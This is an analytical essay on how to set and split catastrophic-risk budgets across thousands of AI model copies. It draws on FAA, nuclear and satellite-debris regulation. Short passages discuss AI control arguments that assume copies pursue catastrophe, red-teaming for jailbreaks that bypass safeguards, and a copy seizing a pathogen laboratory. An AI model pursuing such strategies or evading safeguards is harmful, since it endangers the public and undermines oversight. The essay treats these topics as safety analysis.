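The two targets limit different things, and neither contains a mistake. The stricter one limits the chance of any failure, whatever its cost, while the looser one limits the average loss compared with the benefit, however often failures happen. At a failure probability of 1% per copy, at least one failure per window is almost certain if the copies are independent, which exceeds the 0.1% budget about a thousandfold. At 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is ten cents per copy, against a benefit of $10,000.

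The two targets would be equal if a failure cost $100 billion, since $10,000 divided by $100 billion is 1 in 10 million. For failures that cost $1 million, the divided budget is far stricter than costs and benefits can justify. But the divided budget was meant for catastrophes, where the gap is much smaller. If a failure kills 1,000 people and the developer counts each death as a $10 million loss, the total loss is $10 billion. The cost-benefit test then allows each copy a failure probability of 1 in a million, ten times what the divided budget allows.

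Even this would mean a 1% chance of such a disaster every 90 days in return for $100 million of benefit, and many people would refuse. Some of them might accept expected harm as the measure but disagree with the developer about an input, thinking that $10 million is too low a figure for a death or that deaths on this scale do further damage to society. Others would reject the measure itself because they think no price per death could make the comparison legitimate.

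### When losses grow faster than failures

Ten thousand failures often do more than 10,000 times as much harm as one, although the cost-benefit test assumes that harm is proportional. If one hospital's computers go down, nearby hospitals can take its patients, but not if their computers are down too. Nagaraj and Lee similarly note that the financial system can usually absorb one institution's mistake, but not when many institutions depend on the same faulty model. Reid and colleagues note that every instance of an agent can share a single flaw, which has no equivalent in a workforce of people who think independently.

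Suppose the loss is $10,000 times the square of the number of failures in the window. One failure costs $10,000, a hundred cost $100 million, and 10,000 cost $1 trillion. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing, the average is still 100 failures per window, whether or not the copies fail together. If they fail independently, the expected loss is about $101 million, roughly equal to the benefit. If they always fail together, it is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, a hundred times the benefit.

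Defenders of expected harm reply that the fault lies in the severity figure. The developer should estimate the loss for each possible number of simultaneous failures and average over those losses, instead of multiplying the average number of failures by a fixed loss per failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does this on a small scale, in a model of how many of an agent's actions a person should review. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. If errors spread through other unreviewed actions, each additional unreviewed action is more dangerous than the last. In the paper's example, an agent whose expected harm per action is roughly a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions without review. When the harm rises to 80% of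 the review cost, the share falls to 8%.

The reply is correct, but it removes the simplicity that made the test attractive. In the example with squared losses, copies that always fail together would each need a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for the deployment to break even, and doubling the number of copies would halve that target. The developer would again need to know the number of copies and how strongly their failures are correlated, and would also have to estimate the harm from thousands of simultaneous failures without having seen them. Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem in their main cyberattack calculations by holding the harm per successful attack fixed, so those calculations leave out any extra damage from many attacks at once.

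### Losses that cannot be undone

Averaging is most persuasive when a developer can recover from a bad window, and less so when a failure ends the activity or destroys something irreplaceable, since later gains may never come or may not make up for the loss. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) observes that the benefits of automation build up over many successes, while failures are abrupt and hard to reverse, and claims that people who evaluate automation therefore look at the worst case. This may explain their caution, but it doesn't show that caution is the right policy, especially as the paper also notes that a single memorable failure can put people off out of proportion to its likelihood.

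A defender of expected harm can count the loss of future benefits as part of the cost of a failure. Suppose any failure would lead regulators to permanently shut down a deployment that would otherwise have run for another ten years. The forty windows lost, at $100 million each, would be worth $4 billion before discounting. Adding this to the $1 million of direct damage lowers the break-even failure probability from 1% to about 2.5 in a million per copy. This target also tightens as copies are added, because a larger deployment has more future benefit to lose.

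Irreversibility also affects which safeguards help. Monitors and backups normally reduce expected harm by limiting the damage after a copy fails. Nagaraj and Lee prove that neither detection nor reversal can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the action before it takes effect, so it doesn't apply to a copy that must wait for approval. Where the assumption holds, the developer has to make the failure rarer or remove the copy's ability to cause the harm.

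An estimate of expected harm can include the lost future only if someone can put a finite figure on the loss. Such a figure is hard to defend for human extinction, which is one reason some people prefer to plan for the worst outcome.

### Harm to people who get none of the benefit

The cost-benefit test adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large benefit to customers can outweigh a severe risk to a stranger. Kaplan and Garrick's argument that a rational person accepts risk only in return for a benefit doesn't justify this, because the stranger gets no benefit.

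Suppose 200 of the copies control equipment at a chemical works, and each failure has a 1% chance of killing the one person who lives next door. If the developer counts a death as a loss of $10 million, the expected cost of a failure is $100,000. With a benefit of $10,000 per copy, the test allows a failure probability of up to 10%. Even at 1%, the works would have about eight failures a year, and the neighbour would face a roughly 8% annual risk of death. The deployment would still pass easily, because the expected loss would be $800,000 a year against a benefit of $8 million.

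The usual remedy is a separate cap on the risk to any one person, which applies however large the total benefit is. Someone who favors judging by expected harm can adopt this cap and still use the cost-benefit test to choose among the options that meet it. But adopting the cap means conceding that benefits to some people can't always justify risks to others.

Britain's upper limit for a member of the public near a nuclear plant is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. Applying that limit at the chemical works would require each copy to have a failure probability below 1.25 in 100,000 per window, a target 800 times stricter than 1%. The calculation uses only the 200 copies that could harm the neighbour, so doubling the number of copies at the works would halve the target, but adding 5,000 office assistants elsewhere would not change it.

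## The case for planning for the worst outcome

The cap at the chemical works protects one neighbour. Some people want a similar cap on disasters because they believe no benefit elsewhere can make up for certain harms.

People who hold this view may want a probability limit, which permits a very small chance of the gravest outcomes, such as one in a million per window. Or they may want a zero-failure rule, under which no possible input or situation must ever lead a copy to do something unacceptable. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says it believes that society rejects some risks because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". It also reports the objection that rules based on worst cases can lead to decisions about scenarios "bearing little resemblance to reality", at disproportionate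 cost.

### When an average is enough

Whether a developer needs either kind of limit depends on whether the model's mistakes can be repaired. In *Low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes "if we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the model's average behaviour over a long period matters in such a setting, because the developer can collect new data and retrain the model before its errors add up to anything irreversible. In a high-stakes setting, a single error can do damage that retraining cannot undo. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) therefore aims to improve worst-case performance in these settings.

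Christiano makes the idea precise with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest difference that any single decision can make to the outcome. The other, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before a retrained version can take over. Over T decisions, the system should fall short of a well-behaved model by no more than a constant times:

ρk√T

The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before the developer corrects it. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system keeps running. But the guarantee is useless if ρk is as large as everything at stake.

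In the running example, the copies complete a million tasks a day. If retraining takes a week, k is 7 million. If the worst possible mistake costs $10, the copies can do at most $70 million of damage before the correction arrives, and probably far less. If one mistake could cost $1 billion, the developer can't rely on retraining. Because k counts the decisions of every copy, a deployment twice as large also doubles k.

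Mathematicians can prove this kind of guarantee only for training problems simpler than those of neural networks, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. He also warns that low-stakes settings can still be very dangerous. If people don't understand what AI systems are doing, their situation could get worse through many small changes, and retraining helps only if someone notices what has gone wrong.

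The same model can work in both low-stakes and high-stakes settings. A copy that drafts office documents is in a low-stakes setting if someone reads the drafts, while a copy that can delete a hospital's records and their backups is in a high-stakes one. A developer could reasonably judge the first copy by its average performance and set a strict limit for the second. The developer could also lower the stakes for the second copy by putting the backups out of its reach.

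### Limits that tighten with the number of deaths

Regulators of chemical plants often express a limit on grave accidents as a line on a graph. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often per year the plant is likely to have an accident that kills N or more people. Analysts call the plant's own results an FN curve, and they check whether it stays below the limit line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general formula for the line:

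frequency of n or more deaths ≤ C/n^α

C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α determines how quickly the limit tightens as the number of deaths rises. On logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with a slope of -α. With a slope of -1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, which treats large and small accidents neutrally. With a slope of -2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which reflects an aversion to large accidents.

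Britain's criterion is a single point. HSE proposes treating an industrial site as intolerable if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. HSE inspectors later drew a line with a slope of -1 through this point, according to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn. The Dutch line has a slope of -2 and starts at 1 in 1,000 per year.

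| Deaths in one accident | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

An AI developer could borrow the shape of these lines more confidently than their numbers. HSE based its criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the figure may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam. The Dutch line is a reference value that authorities may exceed if they explain why. According to TU Delft, they must also justify accepting a risk below the line.

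The two countries' lines differ partly because people disagree about whether 1,000 deaths in one explosion are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. TU Delft attributes the steeper slope to public aversion to large disasters. HSE's guidance, by contrast, came to prefer the expected number of deaths after research questioned the use of an explicit mathematical penalty for larger accidents. Someone who thinks every death matters equally might still choose the steeper slope for AI, because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing harm that a count of immediate deaths leaves out.

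The Dutch line is also linked to the rule of dividing a budget by the number of copies. TU Delft shows that the line matches a national limit shared among 1,000 independent sites. That limit requires the expected number of deaths per year, plus three standard deviations, to be no more than three. In this calculation, doubling the number of sites halves the frequency permitted at each. The calculation assumes that the sites are independent, which they might not be if copies of one model controlled the equipment at all of them.

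### Two deployments with the same average

Banks and insurers have other measures for rare, large losses. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends two of them for AI. Value at risk is the loss that a company has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of not exceeding. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining cases, here the worst 5%.

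Suppose two developers each run 10,000 copies, every copy has a 1% chance of failing in a 90-day window, and each failure kills one person. In the scattered deployment, exactly 100 copies fail in every window, in different places and at different times. In the clustered deployment, 99 windows in 100 pass without a failure, and in the other all 10,000 copies fail at once. No regulator would license either deployment, but the large numbers make the comparison easier to follow.

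| Measure | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per window | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one death per window | 100% | 1% |
| Value at risk, 95% | 100 deaths | 0 deaths |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 100 deaths | 2,000 deaths |
| Expected deaths plus three standard deviations | 100 | 3,085 |
| Frequency compared with the British line | 40,000 times the limit | 40,000 times the limit |
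| Frequency compared with the Dutch line | 400,000 times the limit | 4 billion times the limit |

The clustered deployment looks perfectly safe when measured by value at risk with a 95% cutoff. Its disaster happens in only 1% of windows, so the value at risk is zero. Raising the cutoff to 99.5% would increase it to 10,000 deaths. Perrier notes the common criticism that value at risk ignores how losses are distributed beyond the cutoff. Expected shortfall includes those losses by averaging over the worst 5% of windows. The disaster happens in a fifth of those windows, so the expected shortfall is 2,000 deaths.

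The last two rows use annual frequencies, with about four windows a year. The scattered deployment has about 400 accidents a year, each with one death, and the clustered deployment has a 4% annual chance of an accident with 10,000 deaths. Both exceed the British line by the same factor because, for a system with only one kind of accident, a slope of -1 amounts to a cap on expected deaths. By the Dutch line, which is steeper, the clustered deployment is 10,000 times worse than the scattered one.

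Anyone who finds the clustered deployment more alarming should therefore use expected shortfall or a slope steeper than -1. The budget for any failure at all, which is split among the copies as B/N, would favour the clustered deployment by a factor of 100.

### Losses without a reliable average

The death tolls in that comparison were given, but a real developer has to estimate losses it has never seen. Perrier suggests starting with data from a similar process that doesn't use AI, such as a warehouse with ordinary robots, and adding a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure. The loss then follows the pattern in that data with probability 1 - ε, and otherwise comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which enormous losses are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

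One such distribution, the generalised Pareto, has a shape parameter ξ that determines how heavy the tail is. With a scale of $1 million, an extreme failure costs $2 million on average if ξ is 0.5 and $100 million if ξ is 0.99. If ξ is 1 or more, the average is infinite. Yet the largest tenth of extreme failures start at $4.3 million when ξ is 0.5 and at only about twice that, $8.9 million, when ξ is 0.99. A developer with ten extreme failures on record would struggle to tell these two cases apart, although their averages differ by a factor of 50. Perrier would let experts choose ε and ξ until better data are available.

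This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a deployment by expected harm, but a probability limit doesn't avoid it. The same change in ξ raises the chance that an extreme failure costs over $1 billion from about 4 in a million to about 940 in a million. Unlike expected harm, though, a probability limit still makes sense when the average loss is infinite.

Perrier also uses a copula to model losses that occur together. A copula combines separate probability distributions into a joint one, so an analyst can change how losses coincide without changing the distribution of each. Perrier's example is a delivery business with successive stages, but the method could also apply to copies of a model. The scattered and clustered deployments differ only in how failures coincide, since each copy has a 1% chance of failure in both.

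The choice of copula matters most for extreme losses. Under the widely used Gaussian copula, the most extreme losses are almost independent even if ordinary losses are correlated, whereas a t-copula allows extreme losses to coincide. A developer who fitted a Gaussian copula to ordinary errors could badly underestimate the chance that thousands of copies fail together.

### How a probability limit changes the per-copy target

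Suppose the developer applies its 0.1% budget to events that kill at least 50 people, then extends it to larger disasters with a limit line. For harms that one copy can cause alone, dividing each limit by 10,000 copies gives these targets over 90 days:

| Deaths in one event | Total limit, slope -1 | Per copy | Total limit, slope -2 | Per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |
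| 500 or more | 0.01% | 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 5,000 or more | 0.001% | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% | 1 in 100 billion |

Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for more severe harms but don't specify how quickly the limits should tighten as severity increases. In the table, the steeper slope makes the target for a disaster with 5,000 deaths 100 times stricter, at about 1 in 900 trillion per task. One advantage of a line over separate budgets for bands of severity is that the limit tightens gradually, so one extra death never makes it 100 times stricter.

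The result is different for harms that require many copies to fail. If each failure kills one person, 5,000 copies must fail to cause 5,000 deaths. The rule for joint failures multiplies the per-copy target by the number of failures required. With a slope of -1, this exactly offsets the tighter limit on deadlier events, so each copy's target is 5 in a million whether the event kills 50 people or 5,000. With a slope of -2, the target falls from 5 in a million for 50 deaths to 5 in 100 million for 5,000. All these targets are safe however the copies' failures are related.

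Under a limit on expected shortfall, the target does depend on how the failures are related. Suppose each failure kills one person and the developer wants no more than 100 deaths on average in the worst 5% of windows. Each copy could have a failure probability of about 0.8% if the copies fail independently, but only 0.05% if they always fail together. Correlation therefore requires a target 16 times stricter here, although it would justify a looser one for harms that any one copy can cause.

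If the developer used 95% value at risk instead, with the same limit of 100 deaths, copies that always fail together could each have a failure probability of almost 5%. The deployment would then meet the limit even though it would kill nearly 500 people per window on average.

### When no failure is allowed

A zero-failure rule gives a yes-or-no answer, not a failure rate. The model fails if any input would make a copy do something unacceptable, even if that input would occur by chance only once in a trillion years. If no such input exists, the failure probability is zero, and 10 million copies are as acceptable as one. The number of copies, the window and the 0.1% budget therefore don't affect the result.

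The best argument for such a strict rule is that attackers choose their inputs. The chance of anyone typing a particular strange prompt may be negligible until someone discovers it and posts it online, after which thousands of people can use it. The failure rate measured in ordinary use is then a poor predictor of future failures. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than the model's users do collectively.

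But developers may be unable to meet the rule. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI described all machine-learning systems of the time as vulnerable to adversarial attack, including systems that played board games at a superhuman level. A strict test would have rejected them all. Ziegler and colleagues tried to make a filter more reliable at keeping injuries out of generated text. They had people search for examples that fooled the filter, with help from a tool, and then trained it on those examples. This method can remove failures that people discover, but it can't prove that none are left.

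A developer has a better chance of meeting the rule by restricting what a copy can do. If a copy has no connection to a power grid, no prompt can make it send the grid a command. Clymer and colleagues call arguments that rely on such external restrictions "control" arguments. The developer assumes that some copies and users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and a red team plays the attackers to look for strategies that work. Even with this worst-case assumption about the copies' behaviour, some probability of error remains because the red team could miss a strategy.

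The Dutch government rejected zero failure as a goal for industrial and flood safety. According to the thesis *How safe is safe enough?*, it preferred working with risk to making "the false promise of absolute safety", since nobody can completely rule out disasters. A developer could likewise accept that nobody can completely rule out failures in a model's behaviour, and still insist on zero failure for a few specific powers, such as launching a weapon, by never giving them to any copy.

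### Extinction in a risk calculation

Human extinction is the gravest harm that people attribute to AI, and critics in 2026 objected to its influence on the debate. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues most directly that once extinction is on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other becomes tolerable. The severity of an outcome is little evidence of its likelihood, and the article argues for giving probability more weight.

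If the developer values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, extinction is a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction per window then means $80 million of expected harm, which would cancel most of the $100 million benefit assumed for the 10,000 copies. A chance of one in 100 million means $800 million and would rule out the deployment. Nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish these two probabilities. If counting future generations put a thousand times as many lives at stake, even a one-in-a-trillion chance would mean $80 million of expected harm.

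The article presents the Manhattan Project physicists as a model. In 1942 they considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it, and the first nuclear test went ahead in 1945.

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal instead argue that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, because an AI-enabled nuclear war would be horrific even if some people survived. They would rather examine plausible catastrophes and how they could happen.

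A supporter of probability limits can accept much of this. The calculation above goes wrong because it multiplies a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss, and a separate limit avoids that multiplication. If the limit for extinction is one in a billion per window, a developer with good evidence that the chance is one in 100 billion has met it and doesn't have to make every sacrifice that would reduce the risk further. The decision then depends on probability, as the critics want, and a limit line also covers the smaller catastrophes that concern Breakthrough Journal.

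Extinction needs a separate limit because it is irreversible. No later window could make up for it, and Christiano's low-stakes case wouldn't apply, because that case depends on being able to retrain the model afterwards. HSE reasons similarly about industrial hazards, moving towards stricter measures as uncertainty increases and considering whether the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations.

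This reply is a convincing reason to have a limit, but it doesn't explain how a developer could show that it has met one. The physicists of 1942 could calculate an answer from theory, but no comparable theory exists for AI. If a developer must prove that the chance of extinction is below one in a billion and nobody knows how to do so, the limit amounts to a ban, and the critics' objection applies again.

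HSE doesn't treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of safety, though it accepts that finding nothing after a thorough and persistent search may be informative. Such a search could support a developer's case, but it is hard to see how it could justify a figure as low as one in a billion. A limit would be easier to apply to particular steps towards a catastrophe, such as a copy gaining control of a laboratory that can make pathogens, because a developer can test for those steps and block them.

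## Whether the budget should stay fixed as copies are added

All the targets so far are for 10,000 copies, but a successful product usually grows. As the developer adds copies, it can either keep the total risk fixed or keep the failure rate per copy, task or hour fixed and let the total risk grow with use.

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and satellites have all had to decide whether a risk budget should stay fixed as more units are added, and an AI developer can learn more from their reasons than from the numbers they chose.

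### From 10,000 copies to a million

Suppose the developer in the running example expands to 1 million copies, each still completing 100 tasks a day. The deployment now handles 9 billion tasks per window. For a harm that any one copy can cause, the two rules give these results:

| | 10,000 copies | 1 million copies, fixed total | 1 million copies, fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability allowed per copy | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
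| Failure probability allowed per task | 1.1 in 100 billion | 1.1 in 10 trillion | 1.1 in 100 billion |
| Total risk per window | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 10% |
| Average time between failures | 250 years | 250 years | 2.5 years |

Under the fixed total, each copy must be 100 times more reliable than before, although its work hasn't changed. If the developer can't improve the model that much, the budget limits the size of the deployment. Ten thousand copies that only just meet the original target would use up the whole 0.1% budget.

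Holding each copy's failure rate fixed lets the developer add copies without making them more reliable. But with 100 times as many copies, a disaster expected every 250 years would be expected every 2.5 years. People who accepted the original risk may not have agreed to the higher one, and nobody is required to ask them again.

A fixed rate also needs a unit that is hard to manipulate. If the developer replaces each copy with ten that each do a tenth of the work, a fixed rate per copy permits ten times the risk for the same output. A rate per task avoids this problem, unless the developer counts each step of a job as a separate task.

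### Aircraft in the air

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is a fixed rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains its origin in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for aircraft makers. British regulators derived the number while certifying Concorde in the 1960s:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours.
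2. They estimated that faults in an aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning distinct ways in which its systems could fail and cause a disaster. An equal share for each was one per billion hours.

The regulators took the last step because checking that all hazards combined stayed below one in 10 million was too much work. This step divides the budget as B/N does, but among failure conditions instead of aircraft. The number of aircraft doesn't appear in the derivation, so a fleet that flies twice as many hours is allowed twice as many accidents.

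An AI developer who borrowed the figure could easily misread it, because it is only one failure condition's share of the total allowed risk. If a model had 100 separate ways of causing a catastrophe, each exactly at the limit, 10,000 copies running around the clock would cause about two catastrophes per window on average.

The FAA also warns that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". The values apply alongside a stricter rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. The agency has kept the numbers because aircraft designed under both rules have proved acceptably safe in service. The safety record of these aircraft is therefore weak evidence that a fixed rate would be enough by itself.

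The argument for measuring risk by the hour is that it describes what a passenger faces. The International Federation of Airworthiness says that time of exposure "relates best to our lives". Someone on a ten-hour flight is exposed to ten hours of risk, however many other planes are in the air. The federation adds that European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to small electric aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. The argument for hourly risk works less well for people on the ground, who are exposed to every aircraft that passes over them.

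### A fault shared by a whole fleet

The FAA does count aircraft once they are in service. When engineers find a fault in planes already flying, they use the method in the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. The agency released a revised draft for comment in 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

The draft has separate guidelines for individual risk and fleet risk. Individual risk is the chance that a person on board dies because of the fault, and the guideline is 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. Fleet risk is the expected number of deaths over the remaining life of all the affected planes if no fix is required, and the guideline is three. For planes that carry fewer than 150 people, the FAA instead counts accidents, weighted by the fraction of people on board who would die, and the guideline is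 0.02, which is three deaths divided by 150.

The draft gives the example of an invented airliner with about 78 people on board. A capacitor in one of its control boxes has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight-hours. An engineer estimates that one short circuit in 200 would lead to a crash, and that a crash would kill 68% of the people on board. Individual risk is then 3.5 in a billion per flight-hour, about 28 times lower than the guideline. But an average of 335 planes will fly for another 33 years, and their fleet risk is 0.03, above the guideline of 0.02. The engineer concludes that the FAA should probably order a repair.

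A fleet of 200 planes with the same fault and failure rate would have met both guidelines. Whether a fleet meets them therefore depends on its size, as it would under a fixed total budget.

This is a useful precedent for AI because a flaw in a model's weights, like a badly designed control box, is present in every unit. A developer could limit both the risk to each user and the total harm expected from any one flaw. It would also need a limit on the total across all flaws. The FAA's guideline allows three deaths per fault, so a fleet with ten faults could meet it with nearly 30 expected deaths.

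The figures are also less precise than they look. The one-in-200 estimate depends partly on the engineer's judgment that one burnt-out control box in 20 would start a fire that the crew couldn't put out. If the true figure were one in 40, the fleet would pass. The FAA calls the values guidelines rather than thresholds, and lets a review board consider how much to trust the analysis. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the handbook then in use gave no explicit guidance on accounting for uncertainty.

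Engineers can also use a limit on fleet risk to work out how quickly they need to act. The FAA's method includes a calculation of how long the fleet can fly before the accumulated risk reaches the guideline. Suppose an AI developer finds a flaw that gives each copy a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of causing serious harm. At that rate, 10,000 copies would use up a 0.1% risk budget in 100 hours, and a million copies would use it up in one hour. With a million copies, the developer would need a way to withdraw a tool or shut down copies almost immediately.

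### Reactors on the same site

Nuclear regulators have traditionally assessed reactors one at a time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, is no more than one accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If six reactors on one site each just meet this goal, the site's risk of core damage could be as high as 0.06% a year. A goal per reactor doesn't limit the number of reactors, so the site's total risk can keep rising as more are added.

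In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off the power that cooled its reactors. Three of the six melted down. Since then, engineers and regulators have argued over whether safety goals should apply to whole sites.

The main argument for a site-wide goal is that the neighbours are exposed to every reactor. The American goal for core damage stands in for the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident. If each of six reactors could add that much, the neighbours' extra risk could be six times what the goal appears to allow. Reactors on one site may also share staff, power lines and cooling water, so trouble at one can make the others harder to save.

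However, a fixed total for each site could make it harder to add a reactor to an existing site than to build the same reactor somewhere new, even though the new site would expose people who had faced no such risk before. An AI regulator could create a similar incentive by setting a fixed total for each data centre or company.

What regulators count also matters, because a limit on how often a site has an accident treats three meltdowns on one day the same as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency has published methods for assessing several reactors together, including accidents that affect more than one of them. These methods can help a regulator estimate the risk of a whole site, but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable.

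Some small modular reactor designs put up to a dozen units in one building. If the goal is set per reactor, an operator that replaces one large reactor with 12 small ones could have up to 12 times as many accidents, although each would probably release less radiation. The same problem arises when one AI copy is replaced with ten that share its work.

### Satellites falling to Earth

Satellite constellations are a closer parallel to AI deployments, since an operator may launch thousands of nearly identical satellites within a few years. The usual American limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a satellite's debris injures or kills someone when it falls to Earth. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites, applies this limit to each satellite separately.

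The FAA objected in a 2023 report to Congress, *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations*, that this approach "does not account for cumulative risk". Its forecast covered 12 proposed constellations totaling 54,902 satellites. If each satellite's reentry carried exactly the maximum risk allowed, the expected toll would be five or six people injured or killed each time operators replaced all the satellites.

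The FAA had commissioned the forecast from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre. The corporation estimated that falling space debris would injure or kill 0.6 people on the ground a year by 2035, or about one person every two years, up from an expected 0.07 in 2021. SpaceX's Starlink satellites accounted for more than 85% of the expected risk in 2035.

SpaceX demanded a correction. In a letter obtained by SpaceNews, SpaceX principal engineer David Goldstein called the analysis "deeply flawed". He said Starlink satellites burn up completely, and the analysts had relied on a 23-year-old study of Iridium satellites, which were not designed to burn up completely. He also said updated filings had cut the planned number of satellites by 7,518. By then, an astronomer who tracks satellites had counted 358 Starlinks that came down, with no reports of debris reaching the ground.

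The FAA had conceded that the added risk would be minimal if SpaceX was right about its satellites burning up. But the Aerospace Corporation replied, in a statement quoted by Geo News (2023), that with thousands of satellites coming down, "even a small amount of debris can impose a significant risk over time".

Most of Goldstein's objections concerned the risk from each satellite, so they don't refute the case for adding up the risks. But they do show how much a small error in that risk can change the total. If each satellite had a one-in-100,000 chance of hurting someone, a tenth of what the limit allows, an observer watching 358 of them fall would almost certainly see no injuries. But a constellation of 50,000 would be expected to hurt one person every two generations of satellites. The difference between no debris and very little debris therefore matters for a large constellation, and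 it is hard to measure because most debris would fall into the sea.

The FAA's report also contains an argument against worrying about the total. Because injuries from space debris are so rare, the agency considers the risk to any one person a better measure than the chance that anyone is hurt. Divided among 8 billion people, 0.6 casualties a year is a risk of about 1 in 13 billion each. (The report gives a risk of this size for 2021, but its total for that year implies about 1 in 110 billion.) Either risk is too small to affect anyone's plans, but 0.6 casualties a year would still mean that someone is hurt about every two years on average.

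### The argument over whole constellations

Under a NASA standard, a satellite's chance of colliding with an object at least 10 centimetres across should not exceed 1 in 1,000 over its time in orbit. A thousand satellites at that limit would have one such collision on average. In *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020), the FCC asked whether to add up the risks of all the satellites in a system. It recognised that a limit on the total would require each satellite in a larger system to be safer.

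The commission asked again in 2024, and Communications Daily (2024) reported some of the replies. Viasat, a satellite internet company that competes with Starlink, favoured a limit on total risk because it would reduce the risk from any one system while letting operators decide how to meet the limit. A trade association for small-satellite companies defended limits on each satellite, saying they allowed more precise assessments and safeguards suited to each design. Communications Daily also reported Viasat's warning, in a later round of replies, that limits per satellite would allow "intolerable levels of collision risk to persist and grow". Amazon's Kuiper, which was planning a constellation of more than 3,200 satellites, opposed a limit on total risk and saw no need for significant changes to the rules.

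The FAA noticed that in earlier comments to the FCC about falling debris, companies that ran or might run large constellations preferred to assess each satellite separately, while other commenters preferred to assess each constellation as a whole. AI companies could well split the same way, with the largest developers favouring a rate per copy. A regulator should expect this self-interest, though it wouldn't make their arguments wrong.

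One compromise is to review a system more closely if its total risk exceeds a threshold. The FCC suggested a threshold of perhaps 1 in 1,000, below which a system could pass without further analysis. For AI, this would avoid banning a useful deployment because of an uncertain estimate. It would also give a growing developer a reason to return to the regulator before it reached a million copies.

The FCC has also tried counting failures after they happen. Some licences use a measure called object-years, which adds up the time each failed satellite will remain in orbit. Twenty failed satellites that stay up for five years each make 100 object-years. In *Space Bureau Seeks to Refresh the Record on Proposed Rules* (2024), the FCC asked whether to use this measure more widely, and whether an operator that had fixed the cause of its failures should be able to reset the count.

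SpaceX must stop adding satellites to its second-generation constellation if the count passes 100, according to SpaceNews. Viasat objected that an operator could launch any number of risky satellites and would have to stop only after enough of them had failed. This objection is strong for AI catastrophes, because the first failure might be catastrophic. A running count would work better for frequent, minor failures, such as copies deleting files without permission.

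### Dividing a total between developers

A fixed risk budget for each developer doesn't limit the total risk to society. If 20 companies each have a 0.1% budget and use all of it, the public faces a risk of about 2% per window. A company could also split its deployment between two subsidiaries and claim a budget for each. Some commenters warned the FCC of the same problem, saying that operators might disguise the size of their satellite constellations. The commission considered rules for deciding which satellites belong to the same constellation, though it thought the way satellites operate often makes this clear.

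Such a limit can even make the public less safe. Suppose a large developer runs a million copies, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of failing per window. Its total risk is 1%, so it fails a 0.1% limit. A small competitor runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of failing. Its total risk is 0.05%, so it passes. If the large developer has to close and a thousand such competitors take over its customers, there will be as many copies as before, but each will be 50 times more likely to fail. The chance of at least one failure per window rises from 1% to about 39% if the copies are independent.

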